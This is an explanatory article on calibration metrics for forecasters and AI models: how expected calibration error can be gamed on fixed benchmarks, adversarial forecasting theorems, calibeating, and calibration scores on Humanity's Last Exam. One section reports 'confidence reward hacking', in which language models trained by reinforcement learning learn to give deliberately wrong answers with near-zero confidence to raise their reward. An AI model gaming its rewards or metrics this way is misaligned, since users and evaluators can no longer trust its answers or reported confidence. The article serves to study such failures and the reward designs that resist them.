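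Hullman notes that doctors and their employers may be legally liable for individual decisions. To rebut a negligence charge, they might have to show that nobody could have made a better decision with the information available. Calibration does not establish this, because two calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities. The doctor can truthfully say that 95% of patients given this confidence were safe at home, but that does not show whether something in this patient's file should have prompted a different decision.

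### When the mix of inputs changes

A system that is calibrated on one mix of questions may not be calibrated on another. If only 10% of system A's questions were sums, instead of 40%, its accuracy would fall from 70% to 55%, although it would answer each kind of question as well as before. Its confidence would still be 0.7. The user who accepts every answer would lose an average of 0.125 per question instead of gaining 0.25. System C, which gives sums a confidence of 1.0 and coin tosses 0.5, would remain calibrated on any mix of the two.

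Even a system like C can lose its calibration if its inputs become harder to answer. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a text model's ECE rose from 0.056 to 0.202 when the same text was in capital letters. A correction fitted on the original text reduced the ECE only to 0.160, while one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.091. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not improve calibration on images with heavy cloud, where ECE was 0.400 before and 0.403 after.

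The first guarantee is weaker when users move a system to a new setting, which is when they most need to estimate losses without labels. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that accuracy estimates based on confidence get worse when the data change.

Thresholds for abstaining have the same weakness. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold for a Qwen language model on easy questions and then applied it to hard ones. The error risk was 23.3%, well above the target. With a threshold set on hard questions, the method was safe on easy ones but answered none of them.

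## How can a fixed benchmark's calibration score be gamed?

A developer can lower a system's calibration error on a fixed set of questions without making the system better at judging its answers. Most methods change the confidences, but some change the answers or how the score is calculated.

### Stating the base rate every time

The simplest method is to always forecast the base rate. In the 1985 paper that reports Schervish's theorem, Seidenfeld describes a weather forecaster in Chicago who always gives a 20% chance of rain. It rains about 20% of the time, so this forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated without looking at a weather map. The constant forecast has a Brier score of about 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), while real forecasters did better, scoring about 0.13.

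Murphy's decomposition adds calibration loss to an uncertainty term and subtracts resolution. The uncertainty term is 0.16 for everyone who forecasts the same occasions. The constant forecast has no resolution and almost no calibration loss, so it scores about 0.16. A real forecaster who scores 0.13 must have resolution about 0.03 larger than their calibration loss. But real forecasters use many different probabilities and can be slightly wrong at each, so a ranking by calibration error alone could put the constant forecaster first.

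*CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside expected calibration error (ECE), because a model can appear well calibrated by predicting its average accuracy for every example. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, study models that score the steps of another model's reasoning. They warn that measures based on bins can "unfairly reward predictor collapse", since a model that always returns the average puts every prediction in one bin, where the error is zero.

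### Keeping the answers and replacing the confidence

A classifier can use the base-rate strategy without losing any accuracy. It keeps each predicted label and replaces its confidence in that label with its overall accuracy. This reduces ECE to 0 and removes all information about which answers to trust.

For example, the classifier got six of the nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads right, so its new confidence is 0.67 for every picture.

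| Measure | Original confidences | 0.67 for every picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| ECE with five bins | 0.104 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The Brier score stays nearly the same because the better calibration happens to offset the lost discrimination. The change would worsen the Brier score of a classifier whose confidences were more informative.

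A developer who gives every answer the same confidence needs to know the classifier's accuracy on the test set to get an ECE of exactly 0, but an estimate works nearly as well. If a classifier is right 70% of the time, and its developer measures this on 1,000 separate questions and reports the result as the confidence for every answer, the ECE on a test of 1,000 questions will typically be about 1.6%. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network had an ECE of 1.3% after temperature scaling. A reader who saw only figures like these could not tell which developer had recalibrated a network and which had given every answer the same confidence.

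*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) says this kind of replacement is perfect according to ECE and accuracy, but is not the right choice if the classifier's whole list of probabilities must be calibrated. Checking class-wise calibration can expose the trick. For example, if the classifier is right about 90% of the pictures it labels "cat" and 50% of those it labels "dog", a confidence of 0.7 is wrong for both labels. But a language model that gives one answer with one confidence has no other probabilities to check.

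### Repairing a bin

Seidenfeld also describes a way to offset past errors with a false forecast. Suppose it has rained on 47% of the days to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, and the forecaster is now certain that it will rain tomorrow. Forecasting 50% instead of an honest 100% would bring the share of rainy days closer to 50%. If the forecaster had already made 100 forecasts of 50%, six of these false forecasts would bring the share to exactly 50%, with rain on 53 of 106 days. Each would add 0.25 to the sum of squared errors, while an honest forecast would add 0.

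*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this strategy works perfectly. Events come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second never happens and the third always happens. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 events, this forecaster says 50% a hundred times, and the number of those events that happen typically differs from 50 by about four, so the ECE is about 0.013.

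A strategic forecaster can avoid even this error:

1. Say 50% for the first event.
2. If it happens, say 50% for the second event as well, knowing that it will not happen. Then say 100% for the third.
3. If the first event does not happen, say 0% for the second event and 50% for the third, knowing that it will happen.

Each block now contains two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which comes true, so the ECE is 0. But the Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

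The problem also arises outside such artificial sequences. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider the smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the forecast. They prove that for any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's total error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of events. Some other strategy keeps the total far lower, at a power of the logarithm of that number.

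These strategies require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A benchmark that collects every confidence before marking any answers does not provide this feedback. However, a developer who knows a model's usual errors can still correct a bin's calibration score. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to 100 answers but gets only 70 right. The developer could take 50 answers that the model always gets right and lower their confidence from 100% to 80%. The bin would then have 120 correct answers out of 150, which is 80%.

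The developer could instead have made an honest correction by changing the original 80% to 70%. Either change reduces ECE to 0, but the honest correction lowers the sum of squared errors from 22 to 21. Repairing the bin raises it to 24, which makes the Brier score worse.

### Choosing the bins

Even if the confidences stay the same, ECE depends on how the evaluator sorts them. The nine pictures give very different results:

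| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| One bin | 0.049 |
| Five bins of equal width | 0.104 |
| Ten bins of equal width, with 0.70 in the lower of two bins | 0.176 |
| Ten bins of equal width, with 0.70 in the upper of two bins | 0.236 |
| Three bins with three answers each | 0.244 |
| Nine bins with one answer each | 0.409 |

One picture has a confidence of exactly 0.70, the boundary between two of the ten bins. Moving it from one bin to the other raises ECE by a third.

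Merging two bins never raises ECE, because errors in opposite directions can then cancel. A developer who can choose the number of bins will therefore usually get a better score with fewer. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that the binned error is the error of a simplified system, which replaces every confidence with the average in its bin. Suppose a system uses two confidences equally often, and is right 78% of the time when its confidence is 62% and 62% of the time when its confidence is 78%. It is less accurate when it is more confident, and its true ECE is 0.16. But in a bin from 0.6 to 0.8, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the binned ECE is 0.

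Bins of equal width can also be a poor fit for modern models. Pavlovic notes that these models' confidences tend to be high, so a few bins at the top get nearly all the weight. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, where most of the stated confidences were values such as 90, 95 and 100. Going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Bins with equal numbers of answers tend to give a less biased estimate, but Pavlovic cites evidence that flexible binning can lead to inconsistent rankings of models.

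Changing the bins can change the ECE without changing which system looks best. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a text model's original confidences had an ECE of 0.133 with five bins and 0.156 with twenty. After temperature scaling, it was between 0.065 and 0.091, depending on the binning rule. Under all five rules tested, temperature scaling came first, isotonic regression second and the original confidences last. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that label every pixel in an image, also found that the ranking of methods was stable between 20 and 50 bins.

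Larger changes in the number of bins can reverse a ranking. In *Making and Evaluating Calibrated Forecasts*, Lu, Hartline and colleagues (2025) compared a set of neural networks using 20 and 2,000 bins, each with equal numbers of answers. The more accurate networks had lower calibration errors with 2,000 bins but higher ones with 20. Someone could therefore make a particular network look better calibrated by choosing the number of bins that favoured it.

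Even if a benchmark fixes its bins in advance, a developer who knows the boundaries can adjust confidences so that opposite errors fall in the same bin.

### Why honest confidences can score worse

Seidenfeld argued that a calibration score over a limited number of forecasts is improper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by not reporting what they believe. This gives them a reason to ignore relevant evidence and report the frequency in a larger group, because that frequency is easier to predict. The Chicago forecaster does this by reporting the rate for all days instead of using the evidence about tomorrow.

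*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) illustrates the problem with two independent events that have true probabilities of 25% and 75%. One forecaster reports these probabilities, and another reports 50% for both. The table gives each forecaster's ECE, calculated without binning, for each possible result.

| Result | Probability | ECE of the honest forecaster | ECE of the constant forecaster |
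|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event happens | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both events happen | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only the second happens | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the first happens | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.188 |

The honest forecaster's average ECE is twice the constant forecaster's. The constant forecaster has the lower ECE even when only the second event happens, as the honest forecaster thought likely. The Brier score, for which lower is also better, ranks the honest forecaster first, with an average of 0.188 against 0.25 for the constant one.

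More data does not necessarily help. In another example from Hartline and colleagues, each event has its own true probability, drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities, so practically no two forecasts are the same. Without binning, ECE compares each forecast with a single outcome of 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away, so the honest forecaster's ECE is at least 1/3, and about 0.48 on average, however many events there are. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE of about 0.013 after 1,000 events, and it tends to zero as more events are added. A forecaster who always says 55% is miscalibrated but still scores about 0.05.

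The honest forecaster in this example is perfectly calibrated, so its high ECE comes entirely from chance. In each group of equal or similar forecasts, the observed frequency can be too high or too low, and ECE counts both deviations as positive errors because it takes their absolute values. A constant forecast puts all the outcomes in one group, where most of these deviations cancel.

Binning reduces the penalty for honesty but does not remove it. Lu and colleagues consider events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With n events and m bins, the honest forecaster's ECE is roughly proportional to √(m/n), while the constant forecaster's is proportional to 1/√n. For 1,000 events, the average ECEs are approximately as follows:

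| Number of bins | ECE of the honest forecaster | ECE of a constant 50% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

With 100,000 events and 10 bins, the figures would be only about 0.003 and 0.001. On a very large test with few bins, the honest forecaster therefore scores only slightly worse than the constant forecaster, but it gets no credit for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, which the constant forecaster cannot do.

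Hartline and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Take any set of forecasts and any set of outcomes, and replace every forecast with the average forecast. The calibration error never rises, whether it is measured by ECE, binned ECE, smooth calibration error or distance to calibration, which is roughly how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated. For binned ECE, the proof has two steps:

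1. If the gaps in the bins keep their signs, their weighted sum is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. ECE adds up the absolute values of these gaps, so it is at least as large as the absolute value of that difference.
2. If every forecast is the average, all of them fall in one bin, and its gap is exactly that difference.

The theorem applies to every possible set of outcomes, so averaging the forecasts cannot worsen the score. A developer can do this without knowing the correct answers, because the average uses only the system's own confidences. For the nine pictures, the average is 0.716, and using it for all of them reduces the five-bin ECE from 0.104 to 0.049. The score will still be poor if a system's average confidence is far from its accuracy.

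Hartline and colleagues also constructed a truthful calibration measure, for which no other forecasts have a lower expected error than the true probabilities.

### When nobody intends to game the score

Someone who games the score deliberately has better estimates than the ones they report. A team that uses expected calibration error (ECE) to select or train models can end up with equally uninformative confidences without intending to mislead anyone.

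Systems A, B and C answer the same 400 sums and 600 coin tosses, but only C's confidences are right for every question. If the systems give the same answers and k of the coin calls are correct, all three have an ECE of exactly |k − 300| / 1,000, so a team choosing by ECE would have no reason to prefer C. A system that reported many different confidences, all correct, would usually have a higher measured ECE, and the team might reject it. Lu and colleagues therefore argue that truthfulness matters whenever people use a measure to train, select or compare models, as well as when forecasters try to manipulate it.

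Training can have a similar effect. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) tested several training methods intended to make image classifiers better calibrated. The methods lowered calibration error in most cases, but networks trained without them had better refinement, which is closely related to discrimination. The difference in refinement varied between methods and data sets.

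A change in accuracy can also improve ECE, even if a model's average confidence on correct answers and on wrong answers stays the same. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers models that are overconfident in every bin, for which ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Suppose such a model's confidence averages 95% on correct answers and 85% on wrong ones. At 60% accuracy, its average confidence is 91% and its ECE is 0.31. At 80% accuracy, its average confidence is 93% and its ECE is 0.13. A model that had seen some of the benchmark's questions during training could improve its ECE this way while remaining just as confident in its wrong answers.

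A model that chooses both its answer and its confidence can game even the Brier score. If it has a 40% chance of getting a question right and reports 40% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it gets a perfect score of 0. If a benchmark marked "Unknown" as wrong, a system that gave that answer to every question with 0% confidence would have a perfect Brier score and an ECE of 0, despite an accuracy of 0.

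Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". They studied language models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a higher reward. One way to discourage deliberate mistakes is to give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract k times the squared error of the confidence. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being correct and it reports p, its expected reward is

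p − k · p(1 − p).

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence close to 0 scores about 0, so it is the better choice whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. This never happens with k = 1, but with k = 2 it happens on every question that the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

| Probability that the best answer is correct | Expected reward with k = 1 | Expected reward with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
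| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In experiments on question-answering and mathematics data sets, Tan and colleagues found that models could learn to game their confidence on some questions when the reward allowed it. Rewards designed to prevent this were resistant to it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained language models with a reward that combined correctness with the Brier score, which corresponds to k = 1. Calibration improved substantially, and the models remained accurate.

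## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a calibration test over time?

When outcomes arrive one at a time, a person who knows nothing about the weather can come close to calibration over a long series of rain forecasts, whatever the weather does. They do this by choosing partly at random between neighbouring probabilities. They don't need to know the base rate, as a base-rate forecaster does, or which answers are safe, as someone repairing a bin does.

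### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of turning out calibrated if they learn each outcome as they go. This also holds for any set of days a tester picks, such as all days with a forecast near 30% or all days that follow a wet day, as long as the tester decides whether to include each day before its weather is known. The forecasters must be certain that, as the chosen days accumulate, the gap between their average forecast and the share of those days with rain will shrink to zero.

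The proof uses the daily error, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. The forecaster expects this error to average zero, given everything known the day before. Past errors therefore don't help predict the next one, and in the long run the errors average out, like wins and losses in a fair game.

Dawid thought this had "destructive implications" for the idea that rational people must be coherent. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it, but for years the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts are too low. The coherent forecaster must attribute the record to bad luck, no matter how long it continues, because correcting the forecasts would mean giving the same event two probabilities on the same information. Dawid held that nobody should give zero probability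 to something that could happen, as miscalibration clearly can. The paper's remedy is to treat one's own probabilities like the output of a statistical system and revise them when the record is bad, even though this is incoherent.

In a published reply, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not accept this interpretation. Coherence requires only consistency, so a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent. No finite run of days determines what happens in the long run, so Kadane asked what finite record should persuade a forecaster that they are miscalibrated.

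The theorem also implies that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. A long test will therefore rarely reject such a forecaster, but it may also accept one who doesn't know the true probabilities.

### How an adversary defeats a predictable forecaster

Suppose an adversary controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the method is deterministic, so that the same history always leads to the same forecast, the adversary can work out tomorrow's forecast. The adversary then makes it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. If the forecaster always says 50%, for example, it never rains. Every forecast below 50% is too low by more than 50 percentage points, and every other forecast is too high by at least 50, so the calibration error is at least 0.5 for any deterministic method.

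Real weather does not react to forecasts, but the example proves that no deterministic method can guarantee calibration on every possible sequence.

The adversary's rule works only because the test scores forecasts of 49.9% and 50% separately. If they shared a bin, their errors could cancel. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) considers a smoothed test that divides each forecast among nearby bins, in proportions that change gradually with the forecast. A deterministic method can be guaranteed to pass this test, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

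### The Foster–Vohra theorem

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can also defeat the adversary by randomising, without any smoothing. Their paper *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) describes forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature wins if the forecaster can't randomise, but with randomisation some methods come as close to calibration as desired on every sequence of outcomes. The adversary can still adapt to the method and the full record, and sees everything except the forecaster's random draws (Gupta and Ramdas, *Faster online calibration without randomization*, 2022).

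Sergiu Hart found a short proof in 1995, which Hart (2022) sets out in *Calibrated Forecasts*:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, which may itself involve chance. The forecaster could then work out the probability of rain each day, round it to a value such as 5%, 15% or 25%, and announce it. Over many days these forecasts would be nearly calibrated.
2. So for every strategy of the adversary, the forecaster has a good reply.
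3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games with finitely many moves in which both players may randomise. It says that if one player has a good enough reply to every strategy of the opponent, that player also has a single random strategy that does at least as well against all of them.
4. The forecaster therefore has one strategy that works against every adversary, without knowing which one they face.

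The third step is valid because the game is finite and the players can randomise. Reasoning of this form is not valid in general. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. Foster and Vohra wrote up their result in 1991, and the paper appeared seven years later. Hart says that journals rejected it many times on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

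Hart's version also shows that N³ days are enough for a forecaster with N possible forecasts to reach an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. That means 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million days for 0.01. The proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct it.

### An algorithm that looks only at the record

Foster and Hart later gave a simple method. The forecaster chooses each forecast from a fixed set, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and keeps a running gap for each value. The gap is the number of rainy days that followed that forecast, minus the number that would have matched it exactly. The table shows a possible record after 120 days.

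| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days expected | Actual rainy days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Each day, the forecaster does the following:

1. If any value has a gap of exactly zero, forecast that value.
2. Otherwise, find the lowest value with a negative gap. The value just below it must have a positive gap. Here these are 50% and 25%. Such a pair always exists, because the gap at 0% can never be negative and the gap at 100% can never be positive.
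3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the size of their gaps. The gaps are 3 and 2, so the forecaster says 25% with probability 3/5 and 50% with probability 2/5.

The random choice works because it limits how much the adversary can raise the sum of the squared gaps, which is now 19. If the adversary knew that the forecast would be 25%, they could make it rain and raise the sum to 22.6. If they knew that it would be 50%, they could keep it dry and raise the sum to 22.3. When the forecast is chosen at random, the expected sum is only 20.0 if it rains and 19.7 if it doesn't. Rain widens the gap for the 25% forecast but narrows the gap for the 50% forecast, and the probabilities of the two forecasts make these effects nearly cancel on average. They would cancel more closely if the two forecasts were closer together.

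Foster and Hart prove that the total grows slowly enough to keep the calibration error small on any sequence. A slight variant, which uses average gaps instead of totals, reduces the long-run error to half the distance between neighbouring forecasts, or 0.05 for forecasts in steps of ten percentage points. An earlier algorithm in Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) also randomises only between neighbouring values, so the randomisation "only hides the last digit of the forecast".

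The method doesn't use any information about the current weather. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting", because it corrects the calibration of the past record instead of predicting anything. They suggest that this makes the good calibration of some well-known forecasters less surprising. For instance, the election and sports site FiveThirtyEight had given a 10% chance to 107,962 events by June 2019, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart claim only that calibration on yes-or-no events is easy to achieve, not that such forecasters hedge on purpose.

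### Why adding more tests does not help

A tester could also check calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and the forecaster always says 50%. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecaster would fail a test restricted to the days that follow them. Foster and Vohra (2011), who use this example in their survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*, call an instruction for selecting which days to test a checking rule.

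Lehrer (2001) proved in *Any Inspection is Manipulable* that for any list of such checking rules, even an infinite one, a single forecasting scheme passes every test on the list for every sequence of outcomes. The list could include every rule that a computer program can carry out, but then no program could carry out the forecasting scheme. Choosing the test at random does not help the inspector if the forecaster knows the odds used to choose it.

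In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to tests that have nothing to do with calibration. As Foster and Vohra's survey explains, the theorem covers any test that ends after a fixed number of days and gives a forecaster who states the true probabilities, say, a 95% chance of passing. A forecaster who knows nothing can then also pass with 95% probability, whatever happens. The proof again uses the minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew how the data were generated could pass by stating the true probabilities, so the theorem implies that a single random strategy works for every way of generating the data.

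Pomatto's lecture slides *Calibration and Approachability* give an example of a test that a forecaster can pass with very little knowledge. A tester has a benchmark theory and passes anyone whose theory gave the actual outcomes of the first ten days a higher probability than the benchmark did. There are 1,024 possible sequences of rain and no rain over ten days. The forecaster can pick one at random, declare it impossible and use the benchmark's probabilities for the rest, scaled up slightly so that they add up to 1. Every other sequence then has a higher probability than in the benchmark, so the forecaster fails only if the chosen sequence occurs, and passes with a probability of 1,023/1,024.

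Sandroni's theorem also applies to a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score if the tester uses it to pass or fail a single forecaster. A score of 0.25 is the best possible for fair coin tosses but very poor for events that an expert could predict perfectly, and the tester does not know which kind of event is being forecast. The survey recommends such rules for comparing forecasters.

### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing

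There are some tests that a forecaster who knows nothing cannot be sure of passing, because they don't meet one of the theorem's conditions. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, constructed one using the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed one without that assumption.

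Pomatto's slides illustrate the idea with swans. Before seeing any, the forecaster gives the tester a theory that assigns a probability to every possible sequence of white and black swans. The tester finds a number n such that, according to the theory, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n swans are all white and a black one turns up later. The tester rejects the theory if and only if this happens. A forecaster with the true theory therefore fails less than 5% of the time.

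If the theory gives each swan a 50% chance of being white, n is 5. If it gives each a 99% chance, n is 299. A forecaster who chose between these two theories at random would be certain to fail if 299 white swans were followed by a black one. Any random choice among a finite number of theories can fail in the same way, because a long enough run of white swans followed by a black one contradicts them all.

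This protection is expensive:

- **Time.** The tester may have to wait arbitrarily long for a rejection, and how long depends on the theory.
- **Unused forecasts.** The tester needs the forecaster's probabilities for histories that never happen. Tests that use only the forecasts actually made remain open to manipulation, even with unlimited time.
- **Weak detection.** An ignorant forecaster fails on some sequences, but these may be very unlikely. In the swan example, a black swan at the start would let both theories pass, however bad they were. The sequences on which the forecaster fails can form a large set in a topological sense, but *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) points out that this does not give the odds of exposing anyone. Olszewski and Sandroni add that for any finite list of ways the data might arise, an ignorant forecaster can be almost certain to pass under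 each of them.

Foster and Vohra's survey describes easier ways to detect a forecaster who knows nothing, but they need extra assumptions. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a tester can find out which in a fixed time by comparing their forecasts. But if neither does, both may be able to pass. A tester can also exploit limits on the forecaster's computing power. In one test, the tester interprets the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors, so a forecaster who knows nothing would have to factor large numbers to pass.

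### Adding calibration without losing expertise

Someone who knows about the weather could use the hedging algorithm to guarantee calibration, but would have to ignore that knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) ask whether an expert can guarantee calibration and still use what they know. They split the Brier score into calibration loss and a "refinement score", which is the variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast and equals grouping loss plus irreducible loss. The table shows three forecasters in a place where it rains every other day.

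| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration loss | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 75% and 25% distinguishes wet days from dry ones perfectly but uses the wrong numbers. The correction in Schervish's theorem would fix the numbers, but only with hindsight. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can get nearly the same result day by day with a simple rule that replaces each forecast with the share of rainy days among the *previous* days that had the same forecast.

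In the example, the rule has no record to use on the first two days, so it might give 50% on both. From then on it gives 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days. After 100 days its Brier score is 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the original forecasts.

Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", or beating a forecaster's Brier score by that forecaster's calibration loss. It works on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. After t days, the new Brier score exceeds the old refinement score by at most

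k × (ln t + 1) / t,

where k is the number of different forecasts in use. With eleven forecasts, the limit is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. A forecaster with a small calibration loss may therefore have to wait a long time for a guaranteed improvement.

The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated, since they can change every day. A more complicated, randomised method is calibrated and, in the long run, almost as good as the simple rule. Either method can use several experts by treating each combination of their forecasts as a separate forecast, though the number of combinations grows quickly. Because a forecaster can always make calibration loss small without any expertise, Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone.

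*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the calibration guarantee does not depend on using squared errors. If a method's ordinary calibration loss shrinks to zero, so does its calibration loss under every bounded proper scoring rule. Every decision with fixed gains and losses corresponds to a proper scoring rule, and the calibration loss under that rule is exactly what a user loses by trusting the forecasts instead of making the best use of them.

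Calibeating, however, can depend on the score. In one example with ten days, a forecaster says 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. Another says 50% on six days, 100% on two and 0% on two. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. Under the spherical score, another proper rule, the first is slightly better, with a loss of 0.1754 against 0.1757. Each forecaster has information that the other lacks, and the two rules weight that information differently. The simple averaging rule still calibeats under every proper score that changes smoothly with the forecast, and a randomised method does so under every bounded one. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so these results do not cover it.

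### What carries over to a fixed set of questions

The hedging algorithm needs feedback after every forecast, which a benchmark marked only at the end does not give. Without that feedback, no method can guarantee a low expected calibration error (ECE) whatever the outcomes, even if it randomises. If the average confidence is m, the ECE is 1 − m when every answer is right and m when every answer is wrong. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

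Developers rarely need such a guarantee, because the base-rate strategy usually gives a low ECE with less effort than hedging.

Dawid's theorem also depends on feedback. Suppose 1,000 answers all depend on one fact, so they are all right or all wrong, and a forecaster honestly thinks that each has a 50% chance of being right. With feedback, the forecaster would know what to say about the other 999 once the first answer was marked. On a benchmark that is marked only at the end, the forecaster will have an ECE of 0.5. Dawid mentions earlier studies in which people estimated unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. One of the researchers concluded that even these are connected for a person who might be miscalibrated, because the same person is estimating all of them.

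On a fixed benchmark, the closest equivalent of calibeating is ordinary recalibration with separate questions whose answers are known. Foster and Hart note that one correction curve is enough for data from a single point in time, but that forecasts over a longer period may need different curves at different times. Recalibration therefore works only if the separate questions resemble the benchmark. Calibeating works even if the future doesn't resemble the past, but it requires the outcomes as they arrive. Entrants in a forecasting tournament that settles its questions week by week would have these outcomes, so they could use either calibeating or the hedging algorithm.

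## What do calibration scores of current AI systems show?

Evaluators usually test a language model's calibration by asking it a fixed set of questions and having it state its confidence in each answer. One prominent set is *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Scale Labs created with the Center for AI Safety. It has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, all with short answers that another language model can mark.

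The exam's leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. It also lists a calibration error for most of them, calculated as a root mean square (RMS). This differs from expected calibration error (ECE) in squaring the gap in each bin before averaging:

RMS error = √( Σ (n_b / N) · (acc_b − conf_b)² ).

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. With five bins, the RMS error for the nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads is 0.125, compared with an ECE of 0.104. If both measures use the same bins, ECE is between the square of the RMS error and the RMS error. An RMS error of 0.80 therefore means an ECE between 0.64 and 0.80, and an RMS error of 0.20 means an ECE between 0.04 and 0.20.

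### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

When Scale Labs first published results, the models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points. In late November 2026, the top-ranked model got 54.8% right and had a calibration error of 39 points. The table also includes some lower-ranked models whose scores appear in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

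| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error (points) | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked model | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second-ranked model | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
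| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and RMS calibration error. A model's average confidence cannot be higher than this sum, because it differs from accuracy by at most the RMS calibration error. Average confidence equals the sum if the model is overconfident by the same amount in every bin.

Given these limits, newer models may have lower calibration errors mainly because they get more answers right. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is about half of Nova Pro's, but the two could have been almost equally confident on average. The second-ranked model is an exception, since its average confidence was at most 67%.

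How the questions were chosen also affects the scores. A question reached human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence, and the organisers keep only the 200 it gets wrong. On those 200 questions, its accuracy is 0% and its calibration error is 80 percentage points.

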